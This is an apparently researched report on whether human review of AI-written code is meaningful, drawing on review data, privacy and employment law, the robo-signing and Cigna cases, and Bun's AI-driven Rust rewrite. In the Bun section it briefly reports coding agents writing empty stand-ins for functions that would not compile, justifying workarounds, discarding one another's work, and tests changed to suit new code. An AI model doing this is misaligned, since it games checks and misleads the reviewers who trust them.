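Other data from open-source projects show that human review of agents' work is becoming more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected pull requests from 2,860 GitHub repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written ones.

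This result and the habituation finding can both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as opposites. They measured whether any human reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what experienced reviewers decided. A project could start having a human review every agent-written change while its regular reviewers approved more of those changes and wrote less.

The rise in review coverage is also little evidence that the reviews are independent. In an average project, the person who gave the agent its task was the only human who took part in reviewing 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. For human-written pull requests, only the author took part in 21.5%. The person who gave the agent its task is a separate reviewer if we regard the agent as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool. GitHub's rule that people cannot approve a pull request they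 assigned to Copilot fits the second view.

Projects that skipped review seem to have chosen which changes to skip. Among projects that merged agent-written changes without human review, the rate was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. This looks more like an attempt to save attention for riskier changes than general carelessness, although a badly written test can let later defects through.

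At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common over a similar period. It started at 89% of all pull requests, whereas many open-source projects at first merged agents' work unchecked. The two sets of figures may describe different stages of adoption, in which projects first learn to check agent-written code and later have too few people to do it. Nobody has yet followed the same projects through both stages.

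### What reviewers say they do

The survey by Newman and colleagues gives some of the reasons for reviewers' behavior, which records of approvals and comments don't show, though three of its four authors are at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Of the respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the pull requests they had to review, and 22% said it had become easier. In the same group, 42% felt more pressure to review quickly and 13% felt less. Reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more frequent for 47%, by their own account, and less frequent for 19%.

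About a third of reviewers (34%) set aside more time for review. Others are selective: 57% pick out certain things to look at within a pull request, and 41% decide at the start whether to review it in depth, wait for the author or skip it. One interviewee said of being asked to stay in control, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line."

Many also use AI to review, and 78% of those asked said it had improved their reviews. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who did not, probably because those with the longest queues are the most likely to look for help. Almost half (46%) said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

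*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, suggests that reviewers are also becoming stricter. Of those surveyed, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Asked about a refactoring that had passed its automated tests, 52% said they would be likely to accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 20% if AI had. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit. Half said they put off reviewing very large AI-written pull requests that the author had not split up.

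These people may be describing the standard they aim for rather than what they do on a busy day. Reviewers who start out strict may also relax later. In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers approved agent-written pull requests less often than human-written ones in January 2025 and more often by June.

*3100 Opinions* proposes a theory of why some reviewers relax while others become stricter. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model sort the claims in a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. In their theory, a heavy load makes people skim, and AI-written code makes this worse because it looks tidy even when it is wrong. People who distrust AI-written code read it more closely and take longer. Skimming also leads to more skimming, because a reviewer who skims learns less about the code and is less able to judge the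 next change to it.

The researchers present this as a theory for others to test. People who write about their work online are more likely to be enthusiasts, and some have products to sell, so counting the posts that make a claim is a poor way to estimate how common the experience is. The theory is more useful for deciding what to measure. For example, a study that recorded both a reviewer's workload and how suspicious she was of the code might explain why two people with the same workload read so differently.

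### Anthropic's account of its own bottleneck

Companies that build AI coding tools reached this point early. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026) describes the team she directs, which builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She writes that AI assists with all of the team's pull requests and that she had not seen a commit (a saved set of changes) made without it in the past four months. Writing code, writing tests and refactoring rarely slow the team down anymore, and the bottleneck is now verification, code review and security. Part of the question she hears most from other engineering leaders is how people keep up with the reviewing.

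The team stopped having humans review everything. Claude now checks style, finds and fixes bugs, and adds tests. People review where their expertise matters: lawyers judge legal risk, specialists look at security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers judge whether a feature is good. Fung expects this division of work to change as the models improve.

Her article is a company's account of its own product, and it gives few numbers. She says the team produces a lot more code, but does not report how many more changes it merges or how many defects get past the new arrangement. The article is therefore evidence of what a team with easy access to AI chose to do when review became the bottleneck, but not of how well the choice worked.

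Fung recommends that other engineering leaders track how quickly new people become productive, how long pull requests take, and how many commits involve Claude. She warns against mistaking output for success, but none of these three numbers measures whether review still catches bad changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull request times fell in 2026 while more pull requests bypassed human review, so a manager tracking those times would have seen an improvement.

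## When do courts and regulators call a human sign-off empty?

Some laws treat a decision differently if a person took part in it, so courts and regulators have to rule on whether the person who clicked to approve it really took part. Most of these laws concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or loses a job, and none was written with code changes in mind. But they deal with a similar act, in which a person approves something that a machine or a colleague has already worked out.

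### Europe's rule against token reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. Because the rule says "solely", a lender could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "Refuse" whenever its software recommended refusing, and then claiming that a human had decided.

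Under guidance that the EU's data protection regulators completed in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's results and has no actual influence on the outcome. For a human's involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

"Routinely" is hard to apply, because careful reviewers also agree with good software most of the time. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 loan applicants, and 50 of those recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who examines every case and notices 70% of the errors will overturn 35 refusals and agree with the other 96.5%. If only five recommendations are wrong, she will overturn three or four and agree more than 99% of the time. A colleague who clicks through without looking agrees 100% of the time. Their agreement rates are almost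 the same, so a court or regulator can learn little from the rate without knowing how often the software is wrong.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was concerned about reviewers who both routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Under this approach, a high agreement rate is a reason to look for evidence of assessment, which the organization has to supply.

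The EU's highest court, the CJEU, took up a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that it merely supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

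The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court also feared a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to the applicant how it had calculated the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know.

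The court therefore looked at what settles the outcome in practice rather than at who formally decides. It did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score, or what a bank employee would have to do to make the decision her own. But the judgment shows that a later human step does not necessarily turn an automated result into a human decision. The same reasoning would apply to a team whose human reviewers approve nearly everything that an AI reviewer has passed and refuse nearly everything it has rejected, because the AI review would in practice settle the outcome.

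### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put the regulators' idea into statute. It treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This section has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from data. A minister can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

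The same section sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore fall outside the definition if a human could press a "Reject" button, even if nobody ever did. By that standard, almost every approval on GitHub would involve a human, because the reviewer could have refused.

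For everyone else, an empty sign-off has consequences but does not necessarily make the decision unlawful. The act restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, or rely on one legal basis. Otherwise, an organization may automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The ICO, the regulator, says in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making) that this intervention comes after the decision and does not replace human involvement in making it.

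The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026 on what makes human involvement meaningful. The consultation (ICO, 2026) closed on 29 May, and the text was still a draft in June. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires the human reviewer to assess the decision while it can still be changed and to be able to influence the outcome. The reviewer also needs the authority to alter the decision, enough training to understand the system and its limitations, and an understanding of the data behind the result. The organization should record how the reviewer was involved.

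She has to do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Sampling is useful for a large code change because it can show that a system generally works. This law, however, is concerned with whether a human took part in each person's case. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects gains nothing when a reviewer looks carefully at somebody else's application.

The ICO found that reviewers often divide their attention unevenly. Its *Meaningful human involvement* covers employers who use software to score job applicants. Most of them believed the software only supported human decisions, because hiring managers saw the scores and chose whom to take forward. In one case study, a manager can see every applicant's answers and is trained to review all the scores. She studies the applicants marked green, looks at some marked amber, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The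 ICO considers the red applicants' rejections solely automated, even though she clicked on each one.

So in one morning the same manager can make some decisions that count as human and others that do not. She has the same authority, the same training and access to all the answers throughout. But she does not give the red applicants her attention, which is the hardest of these things for anyone else to verify.

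### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

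These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The *National Law Review* reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 addresses the risk that a person with full authority and all the relevant information may still defer to the machine. Its remedy, making reviewers aware of automation bias, is weak because a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve a plausible result at the end of a long day. For the especially sensitive use of identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Both may still trust the same wrong but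 convincing match.

### California's firing law

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law limiting the use of software to discipline or dismiss workers. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

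The law tells the reviewer what to do but does not define an adequate review in detail. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* mentions no minimum time and no requirements for the reviewer's training or authority, and notes that the law leaves "primarily relies" undefined. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". The enacted version lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data that the system itself used, or with other evidence such as personnel files and interviews.

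The evidence a reviewer checks could decide whether the review catches a mistake. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and flags chronic absenteeism. The reviewer checks the employee's file, learns that the absences were legally protected leave, and stops the dismissal. If she had only rechecked the timecards, she would have found the same absences and might have approved the dismissal.

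California's privacy rules are more specific. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes them, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Those rules partly overlap with the firing law. Newsom vetoed a broader version of that law in 2025, partly because he thought the state should first see how well the privacy rules worked, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025).

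The firing law may have more effect through what it makes employers prove. Once someone shows that an employer used software in a dismissal, the employer has to show either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it met the review and notice requirements. It must also tell the dismissed employee in writing that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the result. If nobody did, the notice states something false, which is easier to challenge than a click on an approval button.

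### Ten thousand documents a month

Courts have dealt with false statements of this kind before, in a scandal that involved little automated judgment. In many US states, a lender that wants to take someone's home has to prove the debt in court, usually with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swears to know the relevant facts. After the housing crash, lenders needed huge numbers of affidavits, and several companies had employees sign them in bulk, a practice the press called robo-signing.

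Jeffrey Stephan, who led a signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. That left about a minute for each, if he did nothing else during working hours. When questioned in 2010 about a foreclosure in Maine, he said he did not know what a foreclosure affidavit contained beyond the figures, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign. He did not check that the exhibits were attached. He did not sign in front of a notary, although the document stated that he had.

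Stephan had therefore sworn to the whole of each affidavit after looking at only part of it. By signing, he asserted that he personally knew the facts and that the attached records were genuine. Unlike an auditor's opinion, the form had no place for him to say what he had left unchecked.

GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010. It described the problem as procedural and maintained that the facts about the loans were accurate. That may have been true of most of the loans, but it did not answer the complaint. An affidavit takes the place of a witness, and a court relies on it because the signer is supposed to know the facts. If the signer doesn't know them, the affidavit is worthless as testimony even when the facts are right.

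Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" in *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011). It upheld an order making the lender's side pay the borrower's legal costs for the affidavit dispute but did not find contempt of court. In 2012 GMAC's parent company and four large banks agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. The settlement required signers to have personal knowledge based on a review of the records. It also required the companies to employ enough people for each to have reasonable time for the work, and banned bonuses that rewarded haste.

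Forging signatures led to prison in at least one case. Lorraine Brown ran DocX, whose staff signed other people's names on mortgage documents. In 2013 a federal judge sentenced her to five years for her part in a scheme that produced more than a million fraudulent documents. Stephan signed his own name, so examining the handwriting could not have revealed the problem. It came out because borrowers' lawyers were able to question him under oath.

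### An average of 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed denials much faster than Stephan signed affidavits. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx that compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna did not consider justified. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

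An average of 1.2 seconds per claim leaves little room for a few careful reviews among many quick ones. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each of just 1% of the claims, they would have had no time left for the other 99%. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

A doctor's sign-off implied that a doctor had judged the treatment not medically necessary. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx used simple sorting technology rather than AI, helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures, and could not deny anyone care because the reviews happened after treatment. Patients could still end up with the bill, and Cigna estimated in one document that only about 5% of them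 would appeal.

Part of Cigna's defense was that PxDx only matched codes against a list. If so, a doctor reading each claim might have added little, because the medical judgment went into the list. Similarly, under the ICO's draft guidance, a shop's payment system that rejects certain cards is only applying a rule that a human has already set, not making its own decision. But whether a treatment was necessary can depend on facts about the patient that a diagnosis code leaves out. And if the list did settle the matter, Cigna could have told patients that a rule had rejected their claims, without attaching a doctor's name.

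Patients sued in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. He found it plausible that insurance plans promising a decision by a medical director did not allow software to make it. In such a ruling, the judge decides whether the allegations would amount to a legal wrong if they were true. At that stage, no court had decided whether what the doctors did counted as review.

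### What the tests have in common

These texts and cases rely on overlapping criteria: authority, competence, information, time and real power to change the outcome. Most of these also affect whether a code reviewer can refuse a bad change. Organizations keep records relevant to all five, but some of those records are much more informative than others.

| Criterion | Records that help | What they leave open |
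| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Job descriptions, system permissions | Whether she felt free to use it |
| Competence | Qualifications, training records | Whether she understood this case |
| Information | Logs of which files she opened | Whether she read them |
| Time | Timestamps, number of decisions per day | What she did with the time |
| Power to change the outcome | Past refusals and what happened after them | Whether she would have refused a bad case here |

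Authority is the easiest to verify but the least informative, since Stephan and the Cigna doctors both had it. Time is the most useful for exposing an empty sign-off, because nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. But a long review time doesn't prove that a real review took place, since a reviewer who leaves a claim open for ten minutes may be doing something else. Oddly, neither the five criteria in the ICO's draft nor the EU guidance mentions time. The mortgage settlement, which regulators wrote after seeing the results of bulk signing, does require it.

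Past refusals bear more directly than the other records on whether the reviewer would have refused a bad case. They are good evidence if the organization also records what happened after each refusal. A reviewer who refused 40 recommendations has little power if her manager reversed all 40. A reviewer with no refusals is harder to judge, because the software may have made no mistakes that she could see. Agreement rates are hard to judge for the same reason.

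### Does requiring a human make flawed systems acceptable?

A reviewer who meets these tests may still miss bad decisions. Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that most people cannot do what the policies require. In the research he reviews, people often follow bad algorithmic advice, override good advice, and misjudge an algorithm's accuracy. Explanations and training have not reliably solved these problems.

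Green's more worrying claim is that the requirement can do harm even when everyone follows it. Suppose an agency wants to use software that wrongly flags many people for benefit fraud. Without human review, critics would ask whether anyone should use such inaccurate software. If an official has to confirm each flag, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision, and the software's errors seem more tolerable. But if the official misses most of those errors, the public has accepted a bad system because of a safeguard that does not work. Responsibility also shifts from the people who chose the software to the official who uses it.

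He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case. This standard is stricter than the ICO's criteria, which an employer can satisfy by training a manager and giving her authority, without testing whether she notices the software's mistakes.

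Much of the evidence behind Green's argument comes from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where people tend to be less accurate than a statistical model. That evidence applies less clearly when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks, as with the employee on protected leave. Code review includes both situations. A reviewer may be worse than a tool at spotting a misused function and still be the only one who knows that the team promised a customer never to store certain data.

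In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish compares people in automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the blame falls on a person who had little control over what went wrong, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that automation normally flew for them. Many accounts blamed pilot error. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she argues that the automation had helped create the conditions for them.

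A reviewer who approves 12,000 lines on a manager's deadline is in a similar position, because the record includes her name but not the deadline. The two mass-signing cases fit the pattern less well. Stephan became the public face of robo-signing, but the companies paid for the settlement, and the patients sued Cigna rather than its doctors. Investigators are most likely to blame only the signatory when they look only at her approval and don't ask how many items the organization gave her or how long she had to review them.

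### Why keep a signatory at all?

Green objects to relying on oversight that nobody has shown to work, and Elish objects to blaming people for what they could not control. An organization could accept both arguments and still keep people in some decisions. It could give the signatory fewer items to review, more time, and protection from retaliation when she refuses to sign.

A human signatory can also bring in facts that nobody entered into the system, or refuse to take part in something plainly wrong. If she has to examine each item, she also slows down a process that could otherwise repeat the same mistake thousands of times an hour. Robo-signers skipped this examination but still signed the affidavits, so the courts went on treating the affidavits as the work of someone who had checked the facts.

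A signature also identifies someone whom others can question. Borrowers' lawyers could ask Stephan what he had read and whether a notary was present, and his answers exposed a practice that the paperwork had concealed. Logs from a fully automated process might have revealed the same facts, but only if the company kept them and a court could obtain them. Still, by the time Stephan testified, he had been signing thousands of documents a month, and most homeowners facing foreclosure had no lawyer to question him.

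## What did the merge of Bun's million-line rewrite authorize?

Jeffrey Stephan explained what he had checked only when lawyers questioned him. Jarred Sumner, who merged a change of about a million lines in May 2026, published a detailed account of his checks eight weeks later. AI agents had written the change in 11 days, and Sumner was the only engineer directing them. His account lets readers compare what he authorized with what he had examined.

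Bun runs JavaScript, installs packages and runs tests, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and runs Claude Code on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work. The fullest account of the review therefore comes from the person who directed, checked and merged the rewrite, and his employer sells the tool that wrote it.

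### From Zig to Rust in 11 days

Sumner originally wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig and kept having bugs in which code used memory after releasing it, released it twice, or forgot to release it. Another language, Rust, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year. He asked Claude for a close translation that kept Bun's structure so that his team would still recognize the code, which he planned to tidy later.

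Sumner did not expect the rewrite to work. On 5 May, after people had found the unfinished code and started arguing about it, he wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to heise's *AI Porting*. At the busiest point, 64 Claude agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner merged the result on 14 May.

The pull request added 1,009,257 lines in 2,188 files, according to GitHub data reported in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026). Sumner counts 15 more lines and 6,778 commits, while *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* (Liu, 2026) gives 6,755 commits. The merge removed only about 4,000 lines, because the Zig code stayed in place at first.

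No other person approved the change. Liu found that two bots, CodeRabbit and Claude, had approved it, while a review from the only human on the reviewer list was still pending. Liu concludes that this person "hadn't even looked", but the list shows only that he had not submitted a review. Sumner could not approve his own pull request on GitHub, so merging it was the only recorded act by which a human let the change proceed.

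Sumner could not have read all the code. At 400 lines an hour, one reading would take about 2,500 hours, and the whole project lasted 264 hours, including nights. GitHub's page would not have helped much, because it loads only about 2% of a diff this long. Any confidence he had in most of the code had to come from something other than reading it.

### What each of his checks supports

Sumner began with the instructions. In about three hours of conversation with Claude, he worked out how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a porting guide. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts its length at 600 lines. Agents then made a table of how long the memory behind each field in Bun's data structures had to last. AI reviewers checked these documents for mistakes and contradictions, and then Sumner read over them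 himself.

This was probably the best use of his reading time, because one rule in the guide could determine how thousands of lines would look. But a correct guide doesn't show that the agents followed it. The guide told them to end every translated file with a status note, and michaellady found that note in only one of 1,448 files after the merge. A cleanup pass may have removed the others on purpose, but either way the guide doesn't show what the merged code looks like.

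The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others compared the translation with the original and with the guide, and a fourth made corrections. The trial showed that the procedure could work, but three files were too few to show how often it would fail. If a problem affected one file in ten, a random sample of three would include no affected file 73% of the time. The trial also didn't test what would happen when many agents worked in the same copy of the code. About two minutes into the full run, agents began using commands that put aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands.

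In the full run, at least two AI reviewers examined each change. They were separate instances of Claude that did not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. Some of the bugs they found were subtle. In one case, the new code passed a pipe, a channel between two programs, to a library that would close it a moment later. But Rust would release the pipe's memory as soon as that part of the code finished, so the library would have used that memory after its release and then released it a second time. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewer caught the bug before the merge.

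Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies between the Zig and the Rust and enforcing the guide. When agents started writing empty stand-ins for functions that would not compile, and justifying workarounds in long comments, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He says the problem stopped within a few hours.

This is good evidence that the reviewers did real work, but like the defects logged at Cisco, it doesn't show how much they missed. Sumner does not report measuring that, either by planting bugs or by counting the bugs in a sample of code the reviewers had passed. The authors and reviewers were also the same model, so they may have shared blind spots.

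Sumner's strongest evidence was Bun's test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. The suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests on Linux, and more than a million checks each on macOS and Windows. He waited until everything passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He then confirmed that the tests were really running, which was worthwhile after the episode with the empty stand-ins. He also tried some commands on his own machine.

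A change that passes all this is very unlikely to have broken anything the tests cover well. But a million checks cover fewer than a million different behaviors, since a test that checks 1,000 values in a loop counts as 1,000 checks. And if two versions differ only in behavior that no test covers, both pass.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics also complained that some tests had changed to suit the new code. This is true of at least a few tests, though the details make it look less suspicious. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun returned an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. In the last two days before the merge, someone adjusted the depth in tests of this kind, and another commit reversed edits to existing tests. Sumner says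 that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

Finally, he read "a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, though he does not say how many lines or files. As Bun's creator, he was well placed to notice a missing step or a changed condition. His reading also supports his claim that people who understood the old code would understand the new code, at least for the parts he read.

### What 19 regressions show

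By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. The team had fixed them all. Every one had got past the AI reviewers, the tests and his own reading, so they show what kinds of mistakes this process let through.

One of them involved an assertion, a line that checks something the programmer believes is always true. Simplified, the two versions looked like this:

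```
assert(add_file(f) == expected)          // Zig
debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)   // Rust
```

The line adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to update a web page while the programmer edits it, and checks that the file is in the expected place. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program runs the code inside the brackets before calling it and always adds the file.

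The compiler includes a Rust `debug_assert!` check in debug builds, which programmers use while developing. In release builds, which users get, it leaves out the whole line, including the call that adds the file. The server therefore had an incomplete list, and live updating failed in some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages. It would have worked in a debug build.

Comparing the two lines more carefully would not have helped much, because the function, file and expected value all match and the difference lies in how assertions work in the two languages. A reader checking whether the Rust matches the Zig will probably be reassured by the similarity. Someone who ignored the Zig and asked what the Rust line does in a release build would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

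According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code like this, which looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Another regression occurred when Bun read text stored in two-byte units and the data ended with a leftover byte. The old conversion function ignored the extra byte, while the Rust function that replaced it stopped the program. A third made Bun print the package name oxfmt as "oxfmtr". A close translation makes omissions easier to see, but it also produces many lines that look right only because they resemble the original.

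The placeholder constant was a different kind of mistake. Bun keeps a list of long filenames and puts further names into overflow blocks when the list is full. In the Zig version, each block held 2,048 names. An agent translating this code did not yet have the real figure, so it wrote 64 with a comment that this was a stand-in until a later phase, but nobody replaced it.

Sumner says this cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. Those figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

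8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Some real projects reached the lower limit and triggered a mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The code miscounted the blocks by one and tried to use a slot past the end of the list. Under the old limit, a project would have needed more than eight million long filenames to trigger this. Rust checks for this mistake and stopped the program. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version had run without such checks and would have written into memory outside the list.

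A person who reached this line could easily have spotted the placeholder from the comment next to it, but reaching it meant finding one line among a million. The agents had a standard marker for unfinished work, and michaellady found none left at the merge. A search for that marker would have missed this placeholder, which was an ordinary number with an ordinary comment. The code that used the number looked normal, and the test suite passed without exposing the lower limit.

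The count of nineteen regressions includes only those that someone had noticed by July, before the first stable release. Nineteen would be very few for a million lines if the count were complete, but people report a crash or a misspelled package name sooner than a wrong result that looks plausible.

### The critics' case

Kelley (2026) asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust the tests with a million unreviewed lines when they let so many bugs through in the Zig version. Kelley created Zig, so he is not a neutral observer, but he is right that passing the tests could not rule out new bugs of the kind they had missed before. His objection is weaker against the rewrite as a whole, because Sumner was also relying on Rust's compiler to reject many memory errors that the tests had missed.

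The compiler's help depends on how much of the code it checks. Rust lets programmers mark code `unsafe`, which permits operations the compiler cannot verify, such as using a memory address that came from a C++ library. In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the keyword, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. He says 78% of these blocks are a single line, and he expects the number to fall as the team tidies the code. Deno, a competitor also written in Rust, has about 3,000 blocks in 450,000 lines, according to *slopcoding at 90k github stars*. By these counts, Bun uses `unsafe` roughly two and a half times as often per line.

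That is a lot for a project whose purpose was memory safety, but the fairer comparison is with the old Zig code. Zig has no such boundary between verified and unverified code, so none of the old code had an equivalent guarantee. The keyword count can also understate the problem. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a report, made within days of the merge, that a function not marked `unsafe` could leave other code holding a reference to memory that was no longer valid. Code that called this function would have passed the compiler's checks and looked safe to a reader. The report proposed marking the function `unsafe`.

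The most detailed criticism comes from michaellady, who used AI agents to analyze the pull request and withdrew one significant accusation after checking it. The remaining claims can be checked against specific commits and files. Some of the evidence comes from audits by the agents that did the rewrite. One of these audits listed 26 differences in behavior between the Zig and Rust versions and rated four as serious.

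Another audit looked for places where Rust's compiler might produce faulty machine code. For certain references, the compiler assumes that nothing else will change the memory they point to while they are in use. In Bun, JavaScript can run in the middle of a function and change that memory, so the program may continue with an outdated value. The audit began with 277 suspicious places and confirmed 23 faults by inspecting the machine code. By michaellady's count, 22 of these were fixed, and one was still unfixed two days after the merge.

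These audits count in the project's favor, since many teams would not have looked at machine-written code at all. But a commit immediately before the merge deleted the audit reports. Sumner then merged the whole branch as a single commit, so Bun's main history does not show the thousands of steps behind it, including dozens that reversed earlier ones. Michaellady could still recover the material from the branch, but someone who reads only the main history will not find a list of the known problems or a record of which ones the team had fixed.

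Two days after the merge, the team had also patched 36 security problems that an attacker might have been able to reach. The faithful translation may have carried some of them over from Zig. The team dropped three other fixes proposed by an automated process because two would have introduced new memory errors and the third did not work. By July, Sumner reported 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds Bun huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which humans reviewed.

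Liu worries more about the future than about the number of bugs. Some of a program's rules exist only in its author's head, and a translation can preserve each function while breaking a rule that connects several of them. If that causes a strange failure months later, the engineers may have to debug code that none of them has fully read. The close translation reduces this risk, because the people who knew the Zig version can recognize much of the Rust. But that benefit may shrink as the code diverges from the original. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, quotes Sumner as saying in August that most of Bun's pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude", and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests.

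AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) praises the trial run, the reviewers and the staged testing as careful engineering. Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the process if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Few projects have a test suite like Bun's, so the rewrite's success is weak evidence that others could safely merge one in the same way.

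### How the code has done since

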